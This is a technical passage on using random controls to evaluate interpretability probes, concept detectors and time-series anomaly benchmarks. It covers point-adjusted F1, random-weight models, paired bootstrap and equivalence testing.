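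Suppose texts with and without a concept lie 8 standard deviations apart along the best direction, and the noise is equally large in every direction. A typical random direction has a similarity of about 0.02 with the best one, so the two classes are only 8 × 0.02 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations apart along it. A threshold halfway between them gives an accuracy of about 53%. The best of 73,728 random directions has a similarity of about 0.09, which raises the gap to 0.72 standard deviations and the accuracy to about 64%.

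The close match with the Frozen Encoder depends on the choice of 8, and real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The calculation does show that this differs from picking the best of many useless detectors, because a random direction that happens to point partly toward the concept will keep its advantage on new data, while a useless detector's lucky score will disappear.

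A tie between a fitted concept vector and the best of many random directions would therefore mean only that fitting did no better than a wide search. The concept could still be present in the model. A single random direction is much easier to beat, so analysts should report how many directions they tried.

### Random models

The most drastic control randomises the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of them. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained word vectors but randomised the rest. A third was the model before training. As a further control, they fed the trained model random noise in place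 of word vectors, with new noise each time a word occurred.

They judged the SAEs mainly by interpretability, using 100 random latents from each. A language model described each latent from the texts that activated it most, then had to identify passages in which the activating tokens were correctly marked. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the random copies' AUROC overlapped with the trained model's, while the noise control scored near chance. The random copies were also closer to the trained model than to the noise control on most measures of how well an SAE reconstructed the activations.

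The noise control suggests why. In that control, a word has no consistent vector, and the latents lose their clear meaning. In a model with random weights, every occurrence of "tasks" still starts from the same vector, so a latent can learn to respond to that word. "The word 'tasks'" is then an accurate description that is easy to test. Heap and colleagues' examples fit this explanation, since latents from the random copies respond to words or word pieces such as "trainers", "papers", "small" and "Stark". Hewitt and Liang's results also fit, since word identity was easiest to read from the untrained network.

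Heap and colleagues measured this narrowness by the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens, which is low if the latent responds to only one word. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model, but it was generally lower in the random copies and did not show the same rise. Only the trained model had many latents that responded to a variety of words and still had an accurate description. The models therefore differed in entropy in a way that did not appear in their average interpretability scores. Entropy isn't a direct measure of abstraction, though, since the noise control also had high entropy.

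Heap and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why random weights preserve structure. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few features are still active, so an SAE may still find them. Real transformers also contain non-linear steps, and in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found that random networks may make their inputs look sparser. They don't settle which effect explains the results for transformers.

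Trained and random networks don't always tie. Random copies of smaller Pythia models had relatively low interpretability scores, and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work that found clear differences between the two in one-layer transformers and in models trained on chess games.

The paper was originally titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". Its title at ICLR 2026, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, is narrower and emphasises the metrics. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter summarises replies from other interpretability researchers, who accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automated method of describing latents. This objection is compatible with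 the paper's conclusion, because if the method gives high scores for recognising single words, its average score is a poor test of whether an SAE has found anything more complex.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making random models a standard statistical control. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A common analysis found apparently significant activity because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. In a similar test, the paper runs 300 film-review sentences through a BERT language model whose weights are all random. Some components of the activations correlate with sentiment before any correction, and a probe predicts sentiment with better than trivial accuracy.

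A correction for multiple comparisons would remove the individual correlations. It need not remove the probe's success, which may have a real cause. The analysis averages the token vectors of each sentence, and even with random weights this average reflects which words the sentence contains. "Terrible" can therefore help a probe predict a negative review without the model having learned anything about sentiment. For such cases the right comparison is with other random networks. If an analyst applies the same method to B random copies, a standard p-value is

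p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1)

With 19 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. The test shows whether training made a difference, which a comparison with guessing cannot show. The paper adds that randomising only part of a network can answer narrower questions, such as whether the information was already in the word vectors. But even a large gap between trained and random models doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits, or that the model uses the information the probe found.

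### How does a random token compare?

The table sets the random token beside the other controls.

| Control | What the analyst randomises | What stays intact | What a tie suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | The label of each word | Model, text and type of probe | The probe learns arbitrary labels as easily as real ones |
| Random example sets | The images that define the concept | Model and fitting method | Images without a theme give a vector with similar influence |
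| Random directions | The concept vector | Model and test labels | Fitting the vector adds little to picking one at random |
| Frozen features | Part of an SAE's weights | Model and the SAE's other weights | The metric doesn't require learning in the frozen part |
| Random model | The model's weights | Architecture, text and sometimes word vectors | The metric doesn't require what the model learned in training |
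| Random token | The position of the token | Model and concept vector | The chosen position is no more useful than an arbitrary one |

The random token leaves more of the detector intact than most of these controls, so it should often score higher than they do. If a detector ties with a random model, there is no evidence that it depends on anything the model learned. But a detector can tie with a random token even when the model is well trained and the concept vector is excellent, sometimes because the model has spread the concept so widely that almost any token reveals it.

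Beating a random token is weaker evidence about the concept vector than beating a random direction, which would show that the vector carries useful information. Neither control would reveal that a "dog" vector actually responds to grass. To detect this, the analyst needs photographs of dogs indoors and of lawns without dogs.

Combining the controls can show where a random token's score comes from. Suppose a random token reaches an AUROC of 0.70 with a trained language model. The analyst then randomises all the model's weights except its word vectors, refits the concept vector and again uses one random token per passage. If the score falls to 0.62, individual words and the mixing between them by random attention are enough to produce most of the original lead over chance. The remaining 0.08 depends on what the other layers learned in training. If the score stays at 0.70, the random token's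 success is no evidence that the trained model has spread the concept through the passage.

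## Can a detection benchmark reward random guesses?

A benchmark can reward random guesses if its scoring rule gives a detector many chances to be right and few to be wrong. The best-known case is time-series anomaly detection, the search for unusual stretches in data such as sensor readings or server logs. For years, researchers used a scoring rule under which random numbers could score as well as a state-of-the-art method.

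### How point adjustment works

A time series is a sequence of measurements, one per time step, or "point". A detector gives each point an anomaly score and flags the points that reach a threshold. Labels show which points are truly anomalous, and these often form long unbroken stretches.

Point adjustment changes the detector's verdicts before the evaluator computes F1:

1. Take each stretch that the labels mark as anomalous.
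2. If the detector flagged at least one point in it, count every point in the stretch as flagged.
3. If the detector flagged none, count the whole stretch as missed.
4. Leave the verdicts on normal points unchanged.

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) traces the rule to a 2018 paper by Xu and colleagues and explains its practical motive, which is that one alert during a fault may be enough for a timely reaction. In the 2022 paper's worked example, applying the rule raises recall from 0.20 to 0.79 and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 without changing the detector's output.

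### Why guessing pays

Suppose a detector ignores the data and flags each point with probability q. It misses a stretch of length L only if it misses all L points, so it finds the stretch with probability

R = 1 − (1 − q)ᴸ

With q = 0.01 and L = 300, R is 0.95. The detector flags only 1% of normal points, because adjustment doesn't change its predictions on them.

If a share p of all points is anomalous and all stretches have length L, the adjusted recall is R and the false alarms make up (1 − p)q of all points. Putting the expected shares into the F1 formula gives

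F1 = 2pR / (pR + p + (1 − p)q)

For p = 0.1, random guesses have an F1 of 0.93 after adjustment. Without adjustment, the same guesses have a precision of 0.10, a recall of 0.01 and an F1 of 0.02. Flagging every point would give an F1 of 0.18.

The next table shows how the result depends on the length of the stretches, with 10% of points still anomalous. The last column uses the best q for each length.

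| Stretch length L | Adjusted F1 at q = 0.01 | Best adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Real stretches differ in length, and long ones affect the score more because F1 counts points. If a dataset has one stretch of 900 points and ten stretches of 10 points, the random detector at q = 0.01 finds the long one almost every time and each short one about 10% of the time. Its adjusted recall is 0.91, but on average it finds only about two of the eleven anomalies.

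### Random scores and untrained models on real data

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested random scores on five standard datasets. SWaT and WADI come from water-system testbeds, MSL and SMAP from NASA spacecraft, and SMD from servers. The random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.965 on WADI. The table shows the results for the other four datasets, along with the F1 for flagging every point, which is calculated from the share of anomalous points.

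| Dataset | Anomalous points | Flag every point, unadjusted | Random scores, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 12.1% | 0.22 | 0.969 |
| SMAP | 12.8% | 0.23 | 0.961 |
| MSL | 10.5% | 0.19 | 0.931 |
| SMD | 4.2% | 0.08 | 0.804 |

The score on SMD is lower partly because its anomalies are rarer, which makes false alarms weigh more. In the formula, lowering p from 10% to 4.2% with stretches of 300 points reduces the best F1 from 0.94 to 0.87.

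Without adjustment, the random scores fell to the constant-positive floor. The published methods were still in doubt, though, because Kim and colleagues had two more baselines that did not depend on adjustment. One used the size of the input as the anomaly score. The other used an untrained neural network's error in reproducing its input. An untrained network with small weights outputs values near zero, so its error is close to the size of the input, and the two baselines are nearly the same detector.

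The untrained network performed about as well as existing methods on plain F1. The paper names one method, GDN, as better than these baselines on every dataset, but its results show that GDN fell short on MSL. The random scores exposed a fault in the metric, while the untrained network's results raised doubts about the methods and the datasets. If large values alone reveal many anomalies, a good score is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

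### A stricter adjustment

Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K, a rule that counts a whole stretch as detected only if the detector has flagged at least K% of it. They compute F1 for a range of K and use the area under the curve, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of K. A trained model got 0.88 on this measure, and random scores got 0.41.

The same kind of calculation shows why noise scores so much lower. Random guesses flag about a share q of the points in a long stretch, so q must be about K% to pass. This also causes false alarms on about K% of the normal points. With 10% of points anomalous, the best F1 for noise is about 0.53 at K = 20 and 0.31 at K = 50. Averaged over all K, it is 0.38, close to the reported 0.41.

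A very small K offers little protection. *Federated Low-Rank Koopman Learning for Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection in IoT Systems* (2026) uses K = 1 in one of its settings to guard against lucky single hits. In a stretch of 300 points, this requires three hits instead of one. A random detector can still reach an F1 of 0.89 by flagging about 2.3% of points, compared with a best F1 of 0.94 at about 1.2% when one hit is enough.

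### Can noise beat the newer metrics?

Other replacements for point adjustment include affiliation F1 and VUS ("volume under the surface"). Affiliation F1 rewards flags that are close in time to an anomaly. VUS averages the area under a curve over different tolerance margins around each anomaly. VUS-ROC uses the same curve as AUROC, and VUS-PR uses the precision-recall curve.

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested these metrics with detectors that have no information about where the anomalies are. The main data were 250 series from the UCR archive, each with one anomaly that typically covers 0.34% of the points. Lyu counted a metric as inflated on a series if one of these detectors reached 90% of the best score from six real detectors. The table gives the share of series on which this happened with one attempt and with the best of 10 or 41 attempts.

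| Metric | 1 attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The replacements largely work on a single attempt. The inflation comes from the selection effect that Yauney and Mimno studied in prompts, and some metrics are much more susceptible to it than others. Lyu found the same general order among the metrics on most of five further datasets, but the rates varied. On one dataset, NAB, taking the best of 41 attempts inflated even VUS-PR on a quarter of the series.

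The AUROC results arise because anomalous points come in unbroken stretches, so a series holds far fewer independent positives than anomalous points. They are therefore weaker evidence against AUROC, which earlier sections preferred to F1, than they may seem. In the UCR archive, independent noise on a typical anomaly of 101 points gives an AUROC within about 0.03 of 0.5, so repeated attempts gain little. A random walk is more likely to score well by chance because it drifts slowly, giving the whole anomaly nearly the same score. If that score is equally likely to rank anywhere in the series, each walk has an 11% chance of an AUROC above 0.89, about the level needed here, and the best of ten walks exceeds that level 69% of the time. Lyu's 41 attempts included ten random walks, so the observed 60% is about what this simple model predicts.

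A concept detector is usually tested on many separate inputs, so a useless one is less likely to score well by chance. With 700 positive and 700 negative passages, as in POOLBENCH, a useless detector's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.015. With only 20 positives and many negatives, the standard deviation is about 0.065, and the best of 41 independent attempts would have an average AUROC of about 0.64. AUROC on rare concepts therefore requires the same caution about repeated attempts as any other metric.

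### Is the old rule still in use?

Point adjustment was still common when Liu and Paparrizos (2024) introduced TSB-AD, a benchmark of 1,070 time series and 40 detection methods, in *The Elephant in the Room*. They chose VUS-PR as its main metric, partly because it tolerates small delays and doesn't favour noise. In one of their artificial examples, a random score gets a point-adjusted F1 of 0.73, a plain F1 of 0.12 and a VUS-PR of 0.09.

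Many papers have since moved away from the old rule. *CAAD* (2026) makes no direct comparison with methods that rely on adjusted F1, and *CALAD* (2026) drops adjustment and includes random scores as a baseline. Others keep adjusted F1 as a secondary result, including *GT-PSSM* (2026), which puts plain F1 first, and *No Scale Left Behind* (2026), which ranks methods by VUS-PR. The federated-learning paper that uses K = 1 also reports the original one-hit rule as its conventional setting. Zhong, Yu and colleagues' October 2026 survey, *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, strongly advises against adjusted F1 but finds that no replacement is universally accepted.

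*When Does Causality Help in Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still uses adjusted F1 as its default metric, but includes random scores and several other metrics to show how misleading adjusted F1 is. The table compares the random scores with three detectors. The "full model" is a neural network that also uses estimated causal links between sensors, and PSM is another set of server measurements.

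| Detector | Adjusted F1, MSL | Adjusted F1, SMAP | Adjusted F1, PSM | Plain F1, MSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.874 | 0.842 | 0.981 | 0.199 |
| Full model | 0.857 | 0.799 | 0.929 | 0.351 |
| Same network without causal links | 0.868 | 0.799 | 0.948 | 0.357 |
| PCA | 0.907 | 0.841 | 0.907 | 0.385 |

Noise gets a higher adjusted F1 than the full model on all three datasets, though the difference is not statistically significant on MSL or SMAP. But its plain F1 is much lower than the model's. Across 81 series, the full model's gain in adjusted F1 over the simpler network had almost no correlation (0.02) with its gain in VUS-ROC. A researcher using adjusted F1 could therefore keep a component that they would reject under another metric.

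### Do simple baselines still compete?

Better metrics removed the advantage of pure noise, but simple methods often remain hard to beat. In the original comparison on TSB-AD's single-variable series, principal component analysis on short windows, an old statistical technique, ranked first, and more than half of the top 12 methods were statistical. Neural networks did better on series with several variables, where a plain convolutional network ranked first, ahead of more complex designs.

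In *When Foundation Models Are One-Liners*, Zhu, Carpentier and Verbeke (2026) tested five families of large pre-trained models, using forecasting or reconstruction errors as anomaly scores. None differed significantly from two baselines that take one line of code each, moving-window variance and squared difference. The results suggest that anomalies are often no harder for these models to forecast or reconstruct than normal data, contrary to the usual assumption.

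Newer methods sometimes beat simple ones, but simple methods are still necessary baselines. *Surprised by Attention* (2026) reports a VUS-PR of 0.493 for its attention-based detector on TSB-AD's 180 multivariable evaluation series, and the detector beat every baseline on a clear majority of them. *Complexity- and Statistics-Guided Anomaly Detection in Time Series Foundation Models* also reports significant gains over deep and statistical baselines, but its method combines pre-trained models with a statistical one.

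A random control is also useful for evaluating how a detector is chosen. *TSB AutoAD* evaluates systems that automatically choose or build a detector for each new series. More than half of them did not statistically outperform random choice.

### The same search in concept detection

The maximum rule for concept detectors also gives random scores many chances to pass the threshold, one per token. With 300 tokens per input and a 1% chance that each passes, random scores flag 95% of inputs, just as they detect 95% of 300-point stretches.

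The two methods differ in how they treat negatives. Point adjustment gives the detector 300 chances to find an anomalous stretch but counts normal points one at a time. The maximum rule treats positive and negative inputs the same way, so noise also produces a false alarm on 95% of the negatives. The table compares the two methods when 10% of the points or inputs are positive.

| Scoring | Positives counted as found | False alarms | F1 |
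|---|---|---|---|
| Point adjustment | 95% of anomalous points | 1% of normal points | 0.93 |
| Maximum over 300 tokens | 95% of positive inputs | 95% of negative inputs | 0.18 |

The 0.18 is the score for flagging every input. If an anomaly benchmark also divided its normal data into windows of 300 points and counted any window containing a flag as a false alarm, noise would score 0.18 too.

A concept benchmark could still have the same flaw. Suppose it labels the patches of each photograph that show a dog. If flagging one of those patches earned credit for the whole dog, while each wrongly flagged patch counted as one false alarm, random flags would score well on large dogs for the same reason they score well on long anomalies.

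When texts differ in length, the maximum rule can also score above chance on noise under an ordinary metric. Suppose the positive texts have 300 tokens each, the negative texts have 100, and every token score is independent noise. In a pair of one positive and one negative text, each of the 400 tokens is equally likely to have the highest score, so the highest score comes from the positive text three times out of four. The maximum rule therefore gets an AUROC of 0.75, even though the scores contain no information about the concept. Using the score of a random token from each text still gives 0.50.

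## How can one tell why a method failed to beat a random control?

A method can tie with or lose to a random token for six main reasons, and each has consequences that an analyst can check.

| Explanation | Observation that supports it |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't represent the concept | A trained probe with access to every token does no better than on shuffled labels, although the same setup detects an easy concept |
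| Nearly every token carries the concept | The method and the random token both score far above the floor, and AUROC is similar at all positions |
| The method reads the wrong position | The same concept vector works much better at other tokens |
| The metric has a high floor | Both detectors flag almost every input and get the constant-positive F1 |
| The analyst tuned the methods unequally | The gap changes when both get the same search over layers, thresholds and settings |
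| The test is too small | The interval for the difference includes zero and also differences large enough to matter |

Several of these reasons can be true at once. It makes sense to check the floor, the tuning and the size of the test first, because those checks mostly reuse stored activations and can make the other three checks unnecessary.

### Is the concept there at all?

A failed detector is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept, because the detector itself may be at fault. A more flexible probe is a better test. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes an attention probe, which learns where to look as well as what to look for. For an input with token vectors z₁ to zₙ, its score is

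S = w₁(z₁ · v) + … + wₙ(zₙ · v), with wᵢ proportional to exp(zᵢ · u)

Training sets both v, which detects the concept, and u, which determines each token's weight. If this probe succeeds, the concept is present, so the original method failed for some other reason.

If the attention probe fails too, the analyst still needs to check that the setup could have detected something. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) shows how. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight language models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were at chance (AUROC 0.5007). A model fine-tuned to report such changes classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs correctly under the same procedure, so the test was sensitive enough. Linear probes trained on the activations of two models detected the changes with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, which none of 200 refits on shuffled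 labels matched. Those activations therefore contained information about the changes that the models' answers did not reflect. An analyst testing a concept detector can use an easy concept in place of the fine-tuned model.

Analysts should also measure what a probe scores on shuffled labels instead of assuming it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trains control probes with the same capacity and training budget as the real ones, using ten shuffles across three model seeds. The controls score about 0.50, 0.24 and 0.18 on its three tasks, so an accuracy of 0.30 would be below the control on the first task but above it on the third.

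In POOLBENCH, rewritten copies of test passages in the training data are a more likely cause of the five below-chance scores than a missing representation. The five concepts do seem to meet the test for a missing representation, since Agarwal found that even a reference method that uses gradients to find the most relevant tokens fails on them. But a missing representation would give an AUROC of 0.5, not 0.4.

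### Is the method looking in the wrong place?

If the concept is present, the analyst can compute the concept vector's AUROC separately for different parts of the input. Similar values everywhere mean nearly every token carries the concept, while large differences mean the choice of position matters.

The last-token rule in the SuperActivator study scored below the random-token rule on COCO. In the revised paper, with linear separators from Llama, Goldberg and colleagues report an F1 of 0.36 for the last token, 0.41 for the random token and 0.83 for the maximum, against a floor of about 0.32. All three rules use the same kind of vector and the same choice of layers, so the maximum's success rules out a missing concept or a useless vector as the explanation. The last token of a photograph is usually its bottom right corner, which is a poor place to look for most objects.

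### Did both methods get the same chances?

Unequal tuning can create a win as well as a loss. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with ordinary probes on activations. When both used only the last token, the sparse autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of the datasets. They won on 19.6% when they could take the maximum of each feature over all tokens while the ordinary probes still used only the last. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also pool, through attention, and both kinds of probe could choose between pooling and using the last token. More than half of the apparent wins came from giving only one kind of probe access to earlier tokens.

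*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recommends that a matched study fix the model, layer, data split, labels and tuning budget while varying the pooling and other choices. Goldberg and colleagues instead let each rule pick its own layer. Both designs are fair. Fixing the layer isolates the effect of the pooling rule, while letting each rule pick its layer compares the rules as people would use them.

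Testing every rule at the same layer can still favour one of them. Agarwal chose the layer at which mean pooling works best, and argues that this hardly matters because the scores at different layers have rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. But those correlations are computed over every combination of concept and rule. Scores range from about 0.4 to nearly 1 across concepts, while most rules differ by a few hundredths, so the correlations would be high even if the order of the rules changed from layer to layer. Correlating the rules' ranks between layers separately for each concept would be a better check.

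### A worked example

Suppose an analyst wants to find emails that ask for a refund. The test set has 300 emails with such a request and 300 without. A last-token detector gets an F1 of 0.67, and so does the random-token baseline. All the numbers in this example are invented.

When half the emails contain the concept, flagging every email already gives an F1 of 0.67. Both detectors flag nearly every email, so their tie in F1 is almost uninformative. The analyst switches to AUROC and gets 0.53 for the last token and 0.62 for the random token.

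The difference is −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to −0.04, so the test is large enough to show that the last token is worse.

The analyst had tried nine layers for the random token but only the final layer for the last token. Trying the same nine layers for the last token raises its score to 0.56. The difference shrinks to −0.06, with an interval from −0.11 to −0.01, so unequal tuning explains a third of the original gap.

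**Presence.** An attention probe reaches 0.92. On 20 sets of shuffled labels it scores between 0.46 and 0.55. The model does represent refund requests.

The concept vector has an AUROC of 0.90 on tokens inside the request and 0.57 on the rest. The request makes up 15% of the tokens in a typical email that contains one, so a random token averages 0.62. The vector therefore works where the request is, and the concept is concentrated there rather than being present at nearly every token.

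Most of the emails end with a signature, so the analyst removes the signatures and runs both detectors again. The last-token detector now scores 0.74 and the random-token detector 0.64. The last-token detector had failed mainly because its token usually came from a signature. Unequal tuning had exaggerated the loss, and the high floor of F1 had hidden it altogether.

Without that final experiment, the signatures would have supported only a plausible guess. The attention probe couldn't have settled the question either, because it learns its own vector and may succeed even when the original vector is useless.

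### How to run a fair control

A fair comparison with a random token has five parts:

1. Report the constant-positive and coin-flip scores beside it, averaged over concepts in the same way.
2. Give every method the same choice of layers, thresholds and other settings.
3. Average the random token over many draws, or compute its expected score over all tokens.
4. Compare the methods on the same inputs with a paired bootstrap.
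5. Never report the best draw.

Treating a method and its random control equally means giving both the same search over settings, even if the search picks different settings for each. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, each control probe uses the regularisation penalty chosen for the matching real probe. This keeps the two probes alike, but a control with a penalty chosen for it might score slightly higher and would be a stricter test.

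For a fixed concept vector, the average over random draws can be computed without drawing any tokens. The expected verdict for an input is the share of its tokens whose scores reach the threshold. For AUROC, the analyst weights each token of an n-token input by 1/n and compares all tokens from positive inputs with all tokens from negative ones.

The gain in precision can be large. Take 200 positive and 200 negative inputs with hundreds of tokens each. As in the earlier model of a signal at every token, the concept raises each score by one standard deviation, and ρ is the correlation of the noise between tokens of one input. The random token's AUROC is 0.76, with these 95% margins:

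| Correlation ρ | One draw per input | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.046 | ±0.014 |
| 0.5 | ±0.046 | ±0.031 |
| 0.9 | ±0.046 | ±0.044 |

At ρ = 0.1, drawing one token per input would require about eleven times as many inputs to reach the same precision. At ρ = 0.9, the draw adds little noise because the tokens within an input mostly agree.

At ρ = 0.5, the AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.017 across random token draws on the same 400 inputs. The best of 100 draws would average about 0.80 and the worst about 0.72. An analyst could make a method with an AUROC of 0.76 look better or worse than random just by choosing the draw. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.0017.

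The exact calculation doesn't work if the analyst trains a new probe on random tokens, because each draw also changes the training data. The analyst then has to repeat training and testing for many random draws.

In a **paired bootstrap**, the analyst draws a new test set from the old one with replacement, scores both methods on it and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval. Pairing helps because an input that is hard for one method is often hard for the other. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.02 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard error of 0.013, compared with 0.028 for separate test sets. Two methods can therefore differ clearly even if their individual intervals overlap. The analyst should resample passages that are rewrites of each other as a group.

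Resampling inputs is enough to compare two finished detectors, but a claim about the methods that produced them must also account for variation between fits. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated comparisons of training methods whose results varied a lot between training runs. Intervals based only on resampled inputs contained the true difference about 53% of the time instead of the intended 95%, however many runs there were. Resampling both runs and inputs raised this to 84% with two runs per method and to 94–95% with five to eight. For a concept vector, a "run" could mean refitting the vector on a new sample of training examples.

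### When is a tie really a tie?

"No significant difference" means that the data are compatible with a difference of zero, but they may also be compatible with a large one. To show that two methods are equivalent, the analyst chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The methods count as equivalent if the data rule out differences of δ or more in both directions. Statisticians test this with two one-sided tests (TOST). At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ.

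With a margin of 0.02, four invented results would give these verdicts:

| Difference in AUROC | 90% interval | Significantly different? | Shown to be equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | −0.050 to 0.050 | no | no |
| 0.000 | −0.010 to 0.010 | no | yes |
| 0.012 | 0.006 to 0.018 | yes | yes |
| 0.050 | 0.030 to 0.070 | yes | no |

The first result is inconclusive, although papers often describe such results as a tie. In the third, the difference is real but too small to matter.

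The margin should be fixed before the experiment, based on the decision the result will inform. Knopov and Shvai use 0.01 in one case study because a smaller gain would not justify a more complicated training method, though they note that the margin was chosen only during the original study's analysis. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks and uses a margin of 0.03 on its correlation measure, twice the difference allowed between its best layers.

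Equivalence takes a lot of data. In the case study, two training methods had AUROCs within 0.006 of each other, but with two runs each the test couldn't show equivalence (p = 0.33). Knopov and Shvai calculate that it had only about a 3% chance of doing so, even if the methods were identical. The number of runs needed per method is roughly

n = 2τ² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

where τ is the standard deviation between runs, and the constants give a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success. With τ = 0.008 and δ = 0.01, n is 11, and a correction for small samples makes it 12. This number is itself very uncertain, because τ comes from only four runs. Its 95% interval goes from 4 to 3,542 runs.

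The same logic applies to the number of test inputs. If the difference between a detector and a random token has a standard error of 0.024 with 200 positive and 200 negative passages, the 90% interval is about ±0.04, which is too wide to establish equivalence within 0.02. For an 80% chance of establishing it, the test would need about 2,500 passages of each kind.

In POOLBENCH, the random token beats the last token by 0.0009 on average. Agarwal gives each average a 95% margin of ±0.0097. If the errors of the two averages are independent, the 90% interval for their difference runs from about −0.011 to 0.012. The two rules are then equivalent on average within 0.02, but not within 0.01. They can still differ widely on single concepts, such as conditionality in Gemma, where the last token leads by 0.33.

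A test can also establish equivalence trivially. Two detectors that flag every input have exactly the same F1, so they pass an equivalence test with any margin. Something similar may explain why Ferrara could show that the models' answers were within 0.0015 of chance. With 11,216 pairs of continuous scores, the 90% interval would be about ±0.006, which is too wide to show this. But a model that always gives the same answer has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, with no variation. One of the models did this, yet its stated confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. A finding of equivalence therefore applies only to the output and metric that the analyst tested.

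### Random controls that repeat the whole search

The SuperActivator paper uses two other random controls worth copying. Goldberg and colleagues wanted to know whether some attention heads both respond to a concept and strengthen it. They scored each head on both and, for each concept and layer, picked the head whose lower score was highest.

The best of many heads can look good by luck, as can the best of many prompts. Goldberg and colleagues therefore generated 5,000 random directions and repeated the search over heads for each one. The p-value compares the best head for the real concept with the best head for each random direction. They also matched the random directions to the covariance of the model's activations, because a concept vector could beat unmatched directions just by pointing in a direction where activations vary a lot.

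Finally, they corrected for testing many concepts and layers, which is one reason to use thousands of draws. The 20 or so draws that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers sufficient are enough only for a single test. If an analyst runs 100 tests and only one effect is real, that effect needs a p-value of about 0.0005 to remain significant after the usual corrections, far below what 20 draws can give. After the correction, every concept still had at least one such head in every model, with a median of six.

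The second control tests whether these heads matter. Goldberg and colleagues switched heads off one by one, starting with those most aligned with the concept, and measured how fast the gap between the highest and the typical token scores shrank. They then repeated this with the heads in 64 random orders. Starting with the most aligned heads reduced the gap more than the average random order did in 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model. The three exceptions were appliance, electronic and TV, all in the vision model CLIP.

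Chance would give about half, so the overall pattern is strong. The 83 confirmations aren't all independent, though, because related concepts can share heads. The experiment also covers only two datasets and one depth per model, the one with the most aligned heads.

Besides rerunning a detector's whole search with shuffled labels, analysts can rerun it with matched random directions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several controls of this kind that take little compute, some of which need no more than one extra pass through the model. Each control has to suit the method. One randomly rotates all activations. With a fixed concept vector, this amounts to using an unmatched random direction. But if the analyst refits an ordinary linear probe after the rotation, the control is uninformative because the probe rotates too and scores the same as before.

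### Is a random token too weak, or too informed?

A random token should not be the only baseline, because nobody would use it as a detector and beating it proves little. In Goldberg and colleagues' revised COCO results, the maximum beats the random token by 0.42 in F1. Its lead over the best alternative in the study, which is simply to ask the model whether the concept is present, is only 0.14. The smaller number is the better measure of what the maximum adds in practice. The random token is more useful for explaining a result, because it shows how much of a score depends on choosing the right position. Its weakness as a detector also makes it more striking when a standard method loses to it.

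The opposite objection is that a random token carries too much information to be a control, since attention may have given it real evidence about the concept. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which tests whether probes can detect when a video model has seen enough to answer a question, distinguishes a null from a measured baseline. At the model's input layer, the final text token is the same in every version of a question, so a probe on it scores exactly 0.500. Because no other score was possible, this result only confirms that the code works. A probe on the pooled image vectors at the same layer can use the raw picture and often scores higher, so the paper calls it "a measured baseline to be exceeded, not a null".

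A random token is a baseline of that second kind, and the start-of-text marker corresponds to the fixed text token. Researchers who treat a random token's score as chance performance will conclude from a tie that their method found nothing, when both may have found the concept.
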